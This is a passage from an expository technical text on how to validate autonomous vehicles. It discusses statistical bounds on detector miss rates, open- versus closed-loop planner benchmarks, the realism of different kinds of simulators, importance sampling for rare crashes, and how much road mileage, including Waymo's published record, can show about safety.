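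For lidar, the error went the other way. The detector PointPillars scored 54% in real light snow and between 15% and 33% in artificial snow. This comparison is less reliable because the real and artificial sets show different scenes. PointPillars scored exactly 33.20% on several of the artificial lidar sets, including some for snow and bright light, and this appears to be its score on the unaltered recordings. If so, the real snow scenes were easier for the detector than the clear scenes to which Wang and colleagues added snow.

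Making the images look more realistic may not be enough. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real weather, but it does not claim that the ranking of networks carries over to real weather. It also found that networks rank almost identically under lens flare and haze, with a correlation of 0.944, although the two have different causes and may need different fixes. The correlation between frost and real fog in the table may be of this kind.

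Corruption tests can reject weak networks early and with little effort, particularly when they use a broad set of corruptions. But engineers need recordings made in real fog to support a claimed failure rate in fog.

### Slices

A model can have an acceptable average score across conditions and still fail badly in one of them. CenterPoint averages 49.8% over the 21 nuScenes-C corruptions that apply to it, but scores only 11.0% when the lidar scan is wrongly corrected for the car's own movement. Reporting results by slice exposes such failures, but each slice contains much less data than the whole test.

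Suppose a detector finds all of 10,000 independent pedestrians, 300 of them at night. The zero-failure bound puts its overall miss rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence, but its night-time miss rate only below 3/300, or 1%. If 40% of the pedestrians on the road appear at night, a night-time miss rate just under 1% would alone make the detector miss almost 0.4% of all pedestrians, more than ten times the overall bound.

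The 300 must also be separate encounters, because a detector tends to find or miss the same person in frame after frame. If 300 consecutive frames show only six people, they may rule out only miss rates above 39%. A reviewer can check by asking how many separate people, places and nights a slice contains.

Engineers who report many slices also need the Bonferroni correction. With 20 slices, each bound can have only a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. This raises the bound from about 3/n to about 6/n, so the night slice would need 600 pedestrians instead of 300 to support the same 1% bound.

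The number of slices grows quickly when engineers combine conditions. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three distances and five types of pedestrian make 180 slices. A bound of 0.1% on each slice takes 3,000 pedestrians, even before correcting for multiple slices, so the full test would need 540,000. In practice, a team has to choose the combinations that matter most, for instance from accident statistics, and state which ones it left out.

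Engineers also find slices by looking for a common feature among a network's errors. This is a good way to discover a weakness like SMIRK's with the construction worker. But because the engineer picked the slice for its errors, the miss rate measured on the same data will be too high, and a fair estimate requires new examples.

### Reusing a shifted test set

The obvious fix for a bad result in fog is to add fog images to the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an input that is very improbable given the training data. By their definition, fog stops being a corner case once a developer trains on it. The network may well have improved, but its next score on fog measures performance in a familiar condition. RoboDistill's scores on nuScenes-C also measure performance in familiar conditions.

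If the developer trained on the test images, the network may have memorised them, so its score on them is no longer evidence of how it performs even in fog. The developer needs new fog recordings from other days and places. To test how the network performs in unfamiliar conditions, the developer also needs a different condition that was not in the training data. With a foundation model, the developer also has to check whether the pretraining images included the test set, which may be impossible if the model's maker has not published those images.

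A test set can lose its independence even if no network trains on it. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 400 independent pedestrians in fog, and every version has a true detection rate of 90%. Chance gives each score a standard error of 1.5 points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will score about 93%, and the team will report a false improvement of about three points. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect, but a team may try far more than 20.

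To limit overfitting to a shifted test set, a team can use one set for development and give a second to people who do not train the networks. They should record every time someone scores a network on the second set, and replace it after a fixed number of uses. If scores on an old fog set keep rising while scores on newly recorded fog stay flat, the developers have been fitting their networks to the old set.

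## Testing the whole driving system in simulation

A detector's score counts its errors, but their effect on a drive depends on when they occur and how the rest of the system responds. If a detector misses 1% of frames at random, software that tracks objects over time can usually fill the gaps. Another detector with the same score might miss one pedestrian for a whole second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. To see the difference, engineers have to let the complete system drive in a closed-loop test, where its actions determine what it sees next. In an open-loop test, they score its outputs against a recording that stays the same whatever the system proposes.

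Most closed-loop testing takes place in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. But a simulator has its own distribution of streets, traffic and images, which differs from both the training distribution P and the operating distribution Q.

### How a policy creates its own shift

A driving policy turns what the car perceives into driving actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how far mistakes can accumulate when a policy imitates an expert. Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). In the situations that the expert's driving produces, the policy chooses a different action with average probability ε. Then:

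expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

The bound follows in four steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy acts as the expert would, so it meets the expert's situations and its error rate there is ε.
2. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the drive is therefore at most Tε.
3. After that mistake, the car may be in a position that the expert never reached. The policy's error rate there is unknown, so the proof assumes the highest cost for every remaining step, which adds at most T.
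4. A chance of at most Tε multiplied by a cost of at most T gives T²ε.

With T = 1,000 (100 seconds at ten decisions per second) and ε = 10⁻⁵, at most 1% of drives contain a mistake. But each mistake can cause up to 1,000 bad steps, so the average can reach 10 extra bad steps per drive. If the car recovered from every mistake within one step, the average would be Tε, or 0.01.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a version that covers both cases. The extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A mistake that takes 20 bad steps to correct raises the result from 0.01 to 0.2. If a mistake can put the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, u is close to T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

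In this version, ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself creates. Engineers can measure this rate only by letting the policy drive. An error rate measured on recorded human driving supports only the quadratic bound, however large the recording.

Ross and colleagues also give a training method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), designed to achieve a low error rate in those situations. Developers first train a policy on the expert's driving. They then let the policy drive, ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, add these answers to the data and retrain. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant. The constant could be larger than 0.01, so the figure illustrates how the cost grows with T and is not a guarantee for a particular car.

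At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that plain imitation of 30 million examples was not enough, even though other software handled perception and carried out the network's plans. They perturbed the recorded drives to create bad situations and added penalties for undesirable events, and the resulting network drove a real car. Perturbations help only with the kinds of deviation that developers generate. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that neither such augmentation nor closed-loop training overcame distribution shift for its learned planners on the nuPlan planning benchmark.

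### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, which builds 15-second simulations from recorded drives. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan follows the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

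| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM: follows the lane and keeps its distance by fixed rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open: learned from the route and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed: simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed with a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |
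| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it received no information about other road users. PDM-Hybrid's learned correction changes only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the car's controller never uses. The correction doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. PDM-Closed picks its option with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula. *Towards learning-based planning* points out that the reacting vehicles follow the IDM rules, which may favour the IDM planner. However, IDM did almost as well against replayed traffic. Even the human driver's path scores lower when the traffic reacts, falling from 94 to 80, presumably because the simulated vehicles no longer do what the driver was responding to.

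Newer open-loop tests are more informative. The benchmark NAVSIM scores a four-second plan by whether it would cause a collision or leave the road and by how much progress it would make. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in the game-engine simulator CARLA. Across eight planners, the rank correlation was 0.90. For position error, where a perfect predictor would give −1, they report −0.36 across seven planners. (The figures in their table give about −0.14.)

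Even when the correlation is high, the prediction for an individual planner can be poor. On NAVSIM, SafeDrive had the best collision measure of the eight planners and ranked third overall, but it came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the scoring rules behind these results count slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain. Across the eight planners, NAVSIM's progress measure predicted the closed-loop score much better (0.83) than its collision measure did (0.45). The closed-loop score largely rewards completing the route, so a reviewer who cares about safety should ask for the collision results separately.

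NAVSIM also scores each plan separately. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that a planner therefore never receives a camera view that its own plan produced. As a result, the score does not capture how errors compound. Harder recordings help somewhat. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied driving than the older nuScenes benchmark, the planner with the largest position error also drove worst in closed loop, but position error did not reliably predict the order of the others. Guan and colleagues recommend basing any claim on at least one score from real recordings and one closed-loop test with reacting traffic.

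### New road shapes in CARNOVEL

A closed-loop test can still miss a distribution shift if its roads resemble the training roads. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) showed this with CARNOVEL, a benchmark in CARLA. Two existing methods, LbC and DIM, had trained in one virtual town and then succeeded almost 100% of the time on CARLA's standard challenge in another. Filos and colleagues trained them in the first town, on demonstrations from CARLA's autopilot, and then tested them on road shapes that the town lacks.

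| Share of drives completed without a violation | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LbC, from camera images | 0.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| LbC, from perfect scene data | 2.9% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| DIM, from lidar | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| RIP, average of several networks | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| RIP, most pessimistic network | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The second row is the most useful for someone who has only component scores. This version of LbC received the exact state of the scene from the game engine, so it had no perception errors. It still failed on nearly every drive, so improving the detector would not have helped.

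RIP (robust imitative planning), the researchers' own method, trains several networks and chooses the plan with the best average score or the best worst-case score across them. It drove better on all three road shapes but still failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. Disagreement between its networks four seconds before a crash was a useful warning, but DIM's estimate of how likely its plan was did not provide one.

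These methods are old, and each roundabout percentage is based on only 50 drives. The design is still worth copying because it changes the road shape but keeps the same simulator, so a drop in success cannot come from a change in how the simulator draws images.

### What each kind of simulator can vary

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which differences between simulation and reality can make test results misleading. Tests miss failures and create false confidence when the simulator is easier than the road. When it is harder or simply odd, engineers spend time on failures that would not occur on the road. Which problem is more likely depends partly on how the simulator generates its scenes.

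| Simulator | What engineers can vary | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | The car's own path | Other road users do not react, and the sensor data often stay as recorded |
| Game engine | Roads, weather, road users and their behaviour | Artificial images, and only what someone has modelled |
| Neural reconstruction | The car's path and view, close to the recorded drive | Poor images far from the recorded path, and of conditions absent from the recording |
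| Generative world model | Path, layout, weather, time of day and rare objects | Plausible images that may be wrong, and a high computing cost |

Log replay starts from real traffic, but it becomes less realistic as soon as the simulated car departs from what the human driver did. If the car brakes earlier, for example, the recorded vehicle behind may drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work in which such unresponsive vehicles caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports significantly fewer of these "ghost" collisions in a learned simulator whose traffic reacts. nuPlan also does not recompute camera or lidar data for the car's new position, so it can test a planner but not the perception system that supplies the planner's input.

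Game engines such as CARLA compute images from hand-built models, which lets engineers place a pedestrian behind any parked van in any weather. *LaWanle* leaves out CARLA's benchmarks because their artificial images and few scripted scenes allow a policy to overfit to the simulator. The artificial images can also cause false alarms. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a real urban drive in CARLA and tested a camera-based driving model on it. The model failed every run with the game engine's images but completed every run with images reconstructed from the real recording.

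Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional model to the recordings of one drive, often as millions of small coloured blobs (Gaussian splatting), and computes new views from it. *RealEngine* (2025) found that two planners' scores on such images differed from their scores on the real sensor data by about 1%. That comparison was open-loop, so it does not show whether small differences compound. *FlowSim* (2026) explains that the simulator has to extrapolate when the car leaves the recorded path, because the model is fitted to that path alone.

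A generative world model is a large video network that produces the next images from earlier ones and a description of the scene. *X-World 1.6* (2026) uses one in a loop where the policy receives the images and proposes a path, the simulator moves the car, and the world model generates what the cameras would see from there. Waymo (2026) adapted Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3 in this way, and its version outputs both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the traffic or the car's route. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way.

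Such scenes can expose a planner that reacts badly to anything unfamiliar. They are weaker evidence about perception, because there are few real car-lidar recordings of elephants to compare with the generated data. Waymo's announcement includes no comparison between simulated and real behaviour.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) does include a comparison, but with another simulator. Four policies drove through 501 scenes of 20 seconds, once with generated images and once with reconstructed ones. The policies ranked in the same order by collisions and road departures in both. Three of the four were the same network with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. An incident counted only if the car was within four metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works well. Farther out, the reconstructed video became much less realistic and the generated video stayed more stable,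 but the comparison of incidents doesn't cover that region.

Generated video also deteriorates over time. The developers used a standard score to measure how far it was from real video. In 20-second runs, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, where lower is better. A reviewer can check whether failures become more frequent towards the end of simulated runs. If they do, the policy may be reacting to poor images.

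### Searching for rare failures

A simulator that draws scenarios at random spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving, so adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) treats the search as a game of many steps, in which a learning program controls the surroundings, such as the movements of other road users. The program is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for each improbable move, so it learns to find the most likely path to a failure. It doesn't need access to the driving system's internals. A differential version looks for scenarios in which one system fails and another does not, which is useful for comparing an old software release with a new one.

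Lee demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to cars. Corso, Du and colleagues report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that the search tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same type of failure. They found more failures, and more varied ones, by building knowledge of driving into the reward. The search still produces only a list of failures, without estimating how often they occur.

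Importance sampling estimates how often the driving system crashes. Engineers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then correct the result with importance weights that account for how often those conditions occur on the road. Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one of 10,000 encounters, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases and never in the others. The true crash rate is then 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

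*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of runs needed with ordinary random sampling as about 1/(p × e²), where p is the crash rate and e is the acceptable relative error. For a crash rate of 10⁻⁵ and an error of 10%, that is 1/(10⁻⁵ × 0.01), or 10 million runs.

Now let the pedestrian step out in half of all runs. Each crash gets the weight 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 2,000 runs, the engineers should expect 1,000 sudden steps and 100 crashes:

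estimated crash rate = 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 10⁻⁵

The relative error is again about 10%, from 2,000 runs instead of 10 million.

Gains in practice are far smaller, because nobody knows in advance which of many variables leads to a crash. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find a suitable sampling distribution. They ran a batch of scenarios, kept the most dangerous few per cent, adjusted the distribution to produce more like them and repeated the process. On a simulated motorway, this sped up the estimate by a factor of 2 to 20.

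The estimate depends on the assumed scenario distribution. If pedestrians step out in three of 10,000 encounters, the true crash rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate above is only a third of it. A million more runs would narrow the error bar around the wrong value. O'Kelly and colleagues say that the crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that engineers can estimate the real distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. They learned their distribution from recordings of highway traffic, so it would be of little use for a city centre. According to *TeraSim* (2025), the problem is worse for a suite of hand-written scenarios, because its mix of scenarios does not reflect real traffic at all.

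One remedy is to calibrate the simulated traffic against crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) simulates drivers who make human errors, and adjusts the probability of each error until the mix of crash types matches the real one. It assumes that the crash rate from each error is proportional to how often the error occurs. This is reasonable for a crash with a single cause, but if a crash requires two drivers to err at once, doubling the rate of both errors makes it four times as common. Crash statistics also describe collisions between people, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

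A search that concentrates on one kind of danger can also miss others. The method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) selects the most critical other vehicle and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, so crashes that happen only when two vehicles behave unusually probably remain rare in the simulation.

In the pedestrian example, half of the runs have no sudden step, and each of these has a weight of about 2. A single crash among them would add 2/2,000 to the estimate and raise it from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³. A hundredfold jump after one run is a sign that the engineers have sampled the wrong scenarios, so they should report the largest weights along with the result.

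### Comparing the simulator with reality

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* distinguishes direct checks, which compare physical or statistical properties of simulated and real conditions, from indirect checks, which compare how the driving system behaves in each. Showing that simulated images are realistic is a direct check. Engineers also need indirect checks to use a simulated pass or fail as evidence about a real car. The most convincing indirect check is a paired test, in which they run the same scenario in the simulator and with the real vehicle.

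In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Apollo at a test site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, pausing partway. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

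Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy: two unsafe, three they considered marginal and two they considered clearly safe.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
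| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulator was good for identifying unsafe cases. Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Only one of the 15 other runs was unsafe. A team that picked track tests at random would have had to run many more to find that collision.

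The results give much weaker support for the opposite use, clearing a scenario as safe. The third marginal case had more clearance in simulation than one of the clearly safe cases, yet on the track it produced a near miss of 1.94 metres. With 14 of 15 runs in agreement, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 68% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent. About 98% of the simulated cases were safe in simulation. If one in 50 of those were unsafe in reality, simulation would have missed about as many unsafe cases as it found. By the rule of three, ruling this out would take about 150 track runs without a failure, using randomly chosen cases that were safe in simulation. At the researchers' pace of about 25 runs in half a day, that is three days of testing after setting up the track.

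Fremont and colleagues then looked for the causes of the gap. They measured what the car and dummy had done in four track runs and used those measurements to simulate each run five more times. The simulated paths still differed from those on the track, and the five simulations of each run differed from one another even though they had the same conditions.

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localization, actuation, and the computer with its driving software. The likely causes in the track study involve five of these components: a person triggered the dummy by hand, simulated lidar returns were sparser than real ones, GPS errors may have shifted the car's starting point, the simulator may have modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely, and Apollo ran on a different computer.

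When simulated and real driving differ, engineers can narrow down the cause by replacing one part of the simulation at a time with its real counterpart. For example, in a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track while software supplies virtual traffic. If the difference disappears, the simulated steering, brakes or onboard computer probably caused it.

If no track is available, engineers sometimes compare several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. This rule removes many false alarms, but it does not reduce false confidence, because a hazard missing from all three simulators will not cause a failure in any of them. It can also discard a genuine failure that only the most realistic simulator reproduces.

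Evidence from real vehicles is still scarce for generative world models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a driving policy in simulation and in real-vehicle tests. The versions ranked in the same order in both for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a better simulation score goes with fewer such events. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the first correlation is about −0.99 to −0.24. As with artificial fog, the same ranking does not show that these events are equally frequent in simulation and in real vehicles. *X-World 1.6* reports that road testers noticed improvements after training in its simulator, but it gives no road-test figures.

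### Combining simulated and real runs

Engineers can use paired runs to correct a simulated estimate as well as to judge the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, take the average result of n real runs and adjust it for how typical those scenarios were, judging by k further runs in simulation alone. If the real runs happened to include unusually hard scenarios, the simulated results show this and the estimate moves accordingly. A constant error in the simulator cancels out. The variance of the estimate falls from that of the real runs alone by the factor:

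1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. With 500 real runs, 50,000 simulated ones and a correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 0.2, and the estimate is as precise as one from 2,500 real runs alone. With a correlation of 0.5, it is as precise as one from about 660 real runs. The correlation between simulated and measured distances in the track study is about 0.5, so a simulator like that would reduce the number of real runs needed by roughly a quarter.

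The method requires the simulated scenarios to come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it does not solve the problem of an unrepresentative mix of scenarios. It suits quantities that vary from run to run, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian. If none of the 500 real runs contains a crash, the correlation between simulated and real crashes cannot be estimated. Luo and colleagues therefore treat rare failures as a separate task.

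### Judging a simulator's credibility

Published research gives little assurance that simulators in general are accurate enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% report some measurement or validation, but only 26% report results from more than one of four groups: sensor data, the system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that reports results only for sensor data can show that simulated images became more realistic, but not that simulated test results match track results more often.

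A simulator is therefore credible for a particular claim, and an engineer should write that claim down before the comparison starts. Paired runs can refute a claim such as "The simulator predicts whether this car stops for a pedestrian at up to 50 km/h in dry daylight." The record should also state which components the team simulated, how large a difference it will accept, and how it chose the paired cases. A team that repeats only simulated failures on the track can detect false alarms but not false passes, so it should also repeat a random sample of the cases that the car passed in simulation. In the track study, equipment limits kept the researchers from repeating the unsafe cases in which the pedestrian started late, so the agreement they found does not extend to those cases.

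Regulators are interested in such records too, and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers frameworks for simulation credibility. The record can become outdated even if the simulator doesn't change, because a flaw in the simulated images may affect a new detector when it didn't affect the old one. Engineers should therefore repeat at least some of the paired runs after a major software update.

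## What road miles can show

A fleet on public roads drives in real traffic and weather, so its mileage is a direct sample of the operating distribution Q for the places and seasons in which it drove. This evidence does not depend on whether a simulator is credible. But the worst outcomes are so rare that even a very large sample contains few or none of them.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

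Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. Their benchmark was the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With each mile as a trial, the zero-failure equation (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

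The figure is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two deaths about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it takes to measure the fleet's death rate, or to show that the rate is lower than that of human drivers.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
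|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show an improvement, if the true rate is 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The third row follows from the relative error of a count of x failures, which is about 1.96/√x. An error of 20% therefore requires 96 failures, and at the human fatality rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

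Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing the same claim about injuries takes about a seventieth of the miles. That makes injury crashes the practical measure for a real fleet. But a good injury record supports a claim about deaths only if the fleet's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than human drivers' crashes. That may not hold, because a system could avoid most minor collisions and still handle a rare high-speed situation badly.

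### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a vehicle drives its first mile on the road, engineers know something about it from simulation, track tests and checks of its safety software. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the road miles, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over all failure rates. When a test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice about the shape of that distribution can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate meets our engineering goal". It then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement.

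Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's question, with a goal ε of one hundredth of the human fatality rate p. If nobody dies in n miles, the least favourable distribution puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver are then:

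odds after n miles = odds before × e^(n(p − ε))

The assessor starts 90% confident, at odds of 9 to 1, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. This takes ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or about 69 million miles, a quarter of the original figure. An assessor who starts only 10% confident, at odds of 1 to 9, needs 476 million miles.

The 69 million miles raise the odds by a factor of only 2.1, so most of the confidence comes from the prior. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the 90% prior than on the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety software, such as a function that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. If the prior rests on simulation instead, any mismatch between the simulator and the road weakens it too.

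The method is also severe after a failure. With one death, the same formula and 90% prior require about 1.6 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues allow the true death rate to be as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, where a death is almost impossible. The least favourable assumption after a death is that all of the prior confidence was in that rate, so the death sharply reduces that confidence. An assessor who could justify a narrower range of rates would need fewer miles.

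The detail of the records also matters. A safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs without a distinction between these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

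### Moving to a new city or a new software version

All these calculations assume a constant chance of failure per mile, which requires that future miles have the same mix of conditions as past ones and that the software stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test miles as evidence only for the version that drove them, and calls for some road testing of every version. Applied strictly, this rule would reset a fleet's mileage to zero with each update, but ignoring it would treat the previous version's record as evidence for an untested update.

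Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new city or version is no worse than the old one. Suppose a fleet has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence for city B.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed in B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
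| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds many miles to the requirement because the final claim allows only 5% doubt in total. At 80%, city B needs more miles than city A did. The assessor had direct confidence that the vehicle met its goal in A, but has only a comparison for B. Extra miles in A can even increase the number needed in B, because after an extremely long perfect record, the least favourable explanation is that A is exceptionally easy to drive in.

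*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a change of season in one city. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from autumn and winter replace only about 120 in spring and summer, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The example thus moves from harder conditions to easier ones. A company moving from Phoenix to a snowy city would have to argue that the harder conditions are no worse, and weather records would be evidence against that.

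### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes the largest record of this kind on its Safety Impact page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
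|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and numbers of avoided crashes. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and treat the human benchmark as exact. Waymo's own intervals for the reductions also allow for chance in the benchmark, but this makes little difference when the benchmark covers billions of miles.

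Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that NHTSA requires, and the human benchmark from police records and mileage in the same counties. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo also weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busier areas have more crashes. Both rates count the vehicles involved rather than the crashes. An average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

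The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction therefore adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out, but far too little to reverse the result.

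Small samples weaken some of the figures for individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none.

Waymo's total is almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it does not show how the system's rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. The calculation requires a single unchanged system to drive all those miles without a death, and its benchmark includes freeways and every type of vehicle. Waymo says its mileage is still too small for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not publish one.

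### Criticisms and replies

The transport journalist Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that it must report every crash involving an alleged injury or an airbag, and that NHTSA can investigate gaps. Waymo also publishes the report numbers, so outsiders can recalculate the results. However, the comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour may have contributed. Waymo does this because police data leave out such vehicles too. This makes the comparison fair, but the harm that a fleet causes without contact must be counted separately.

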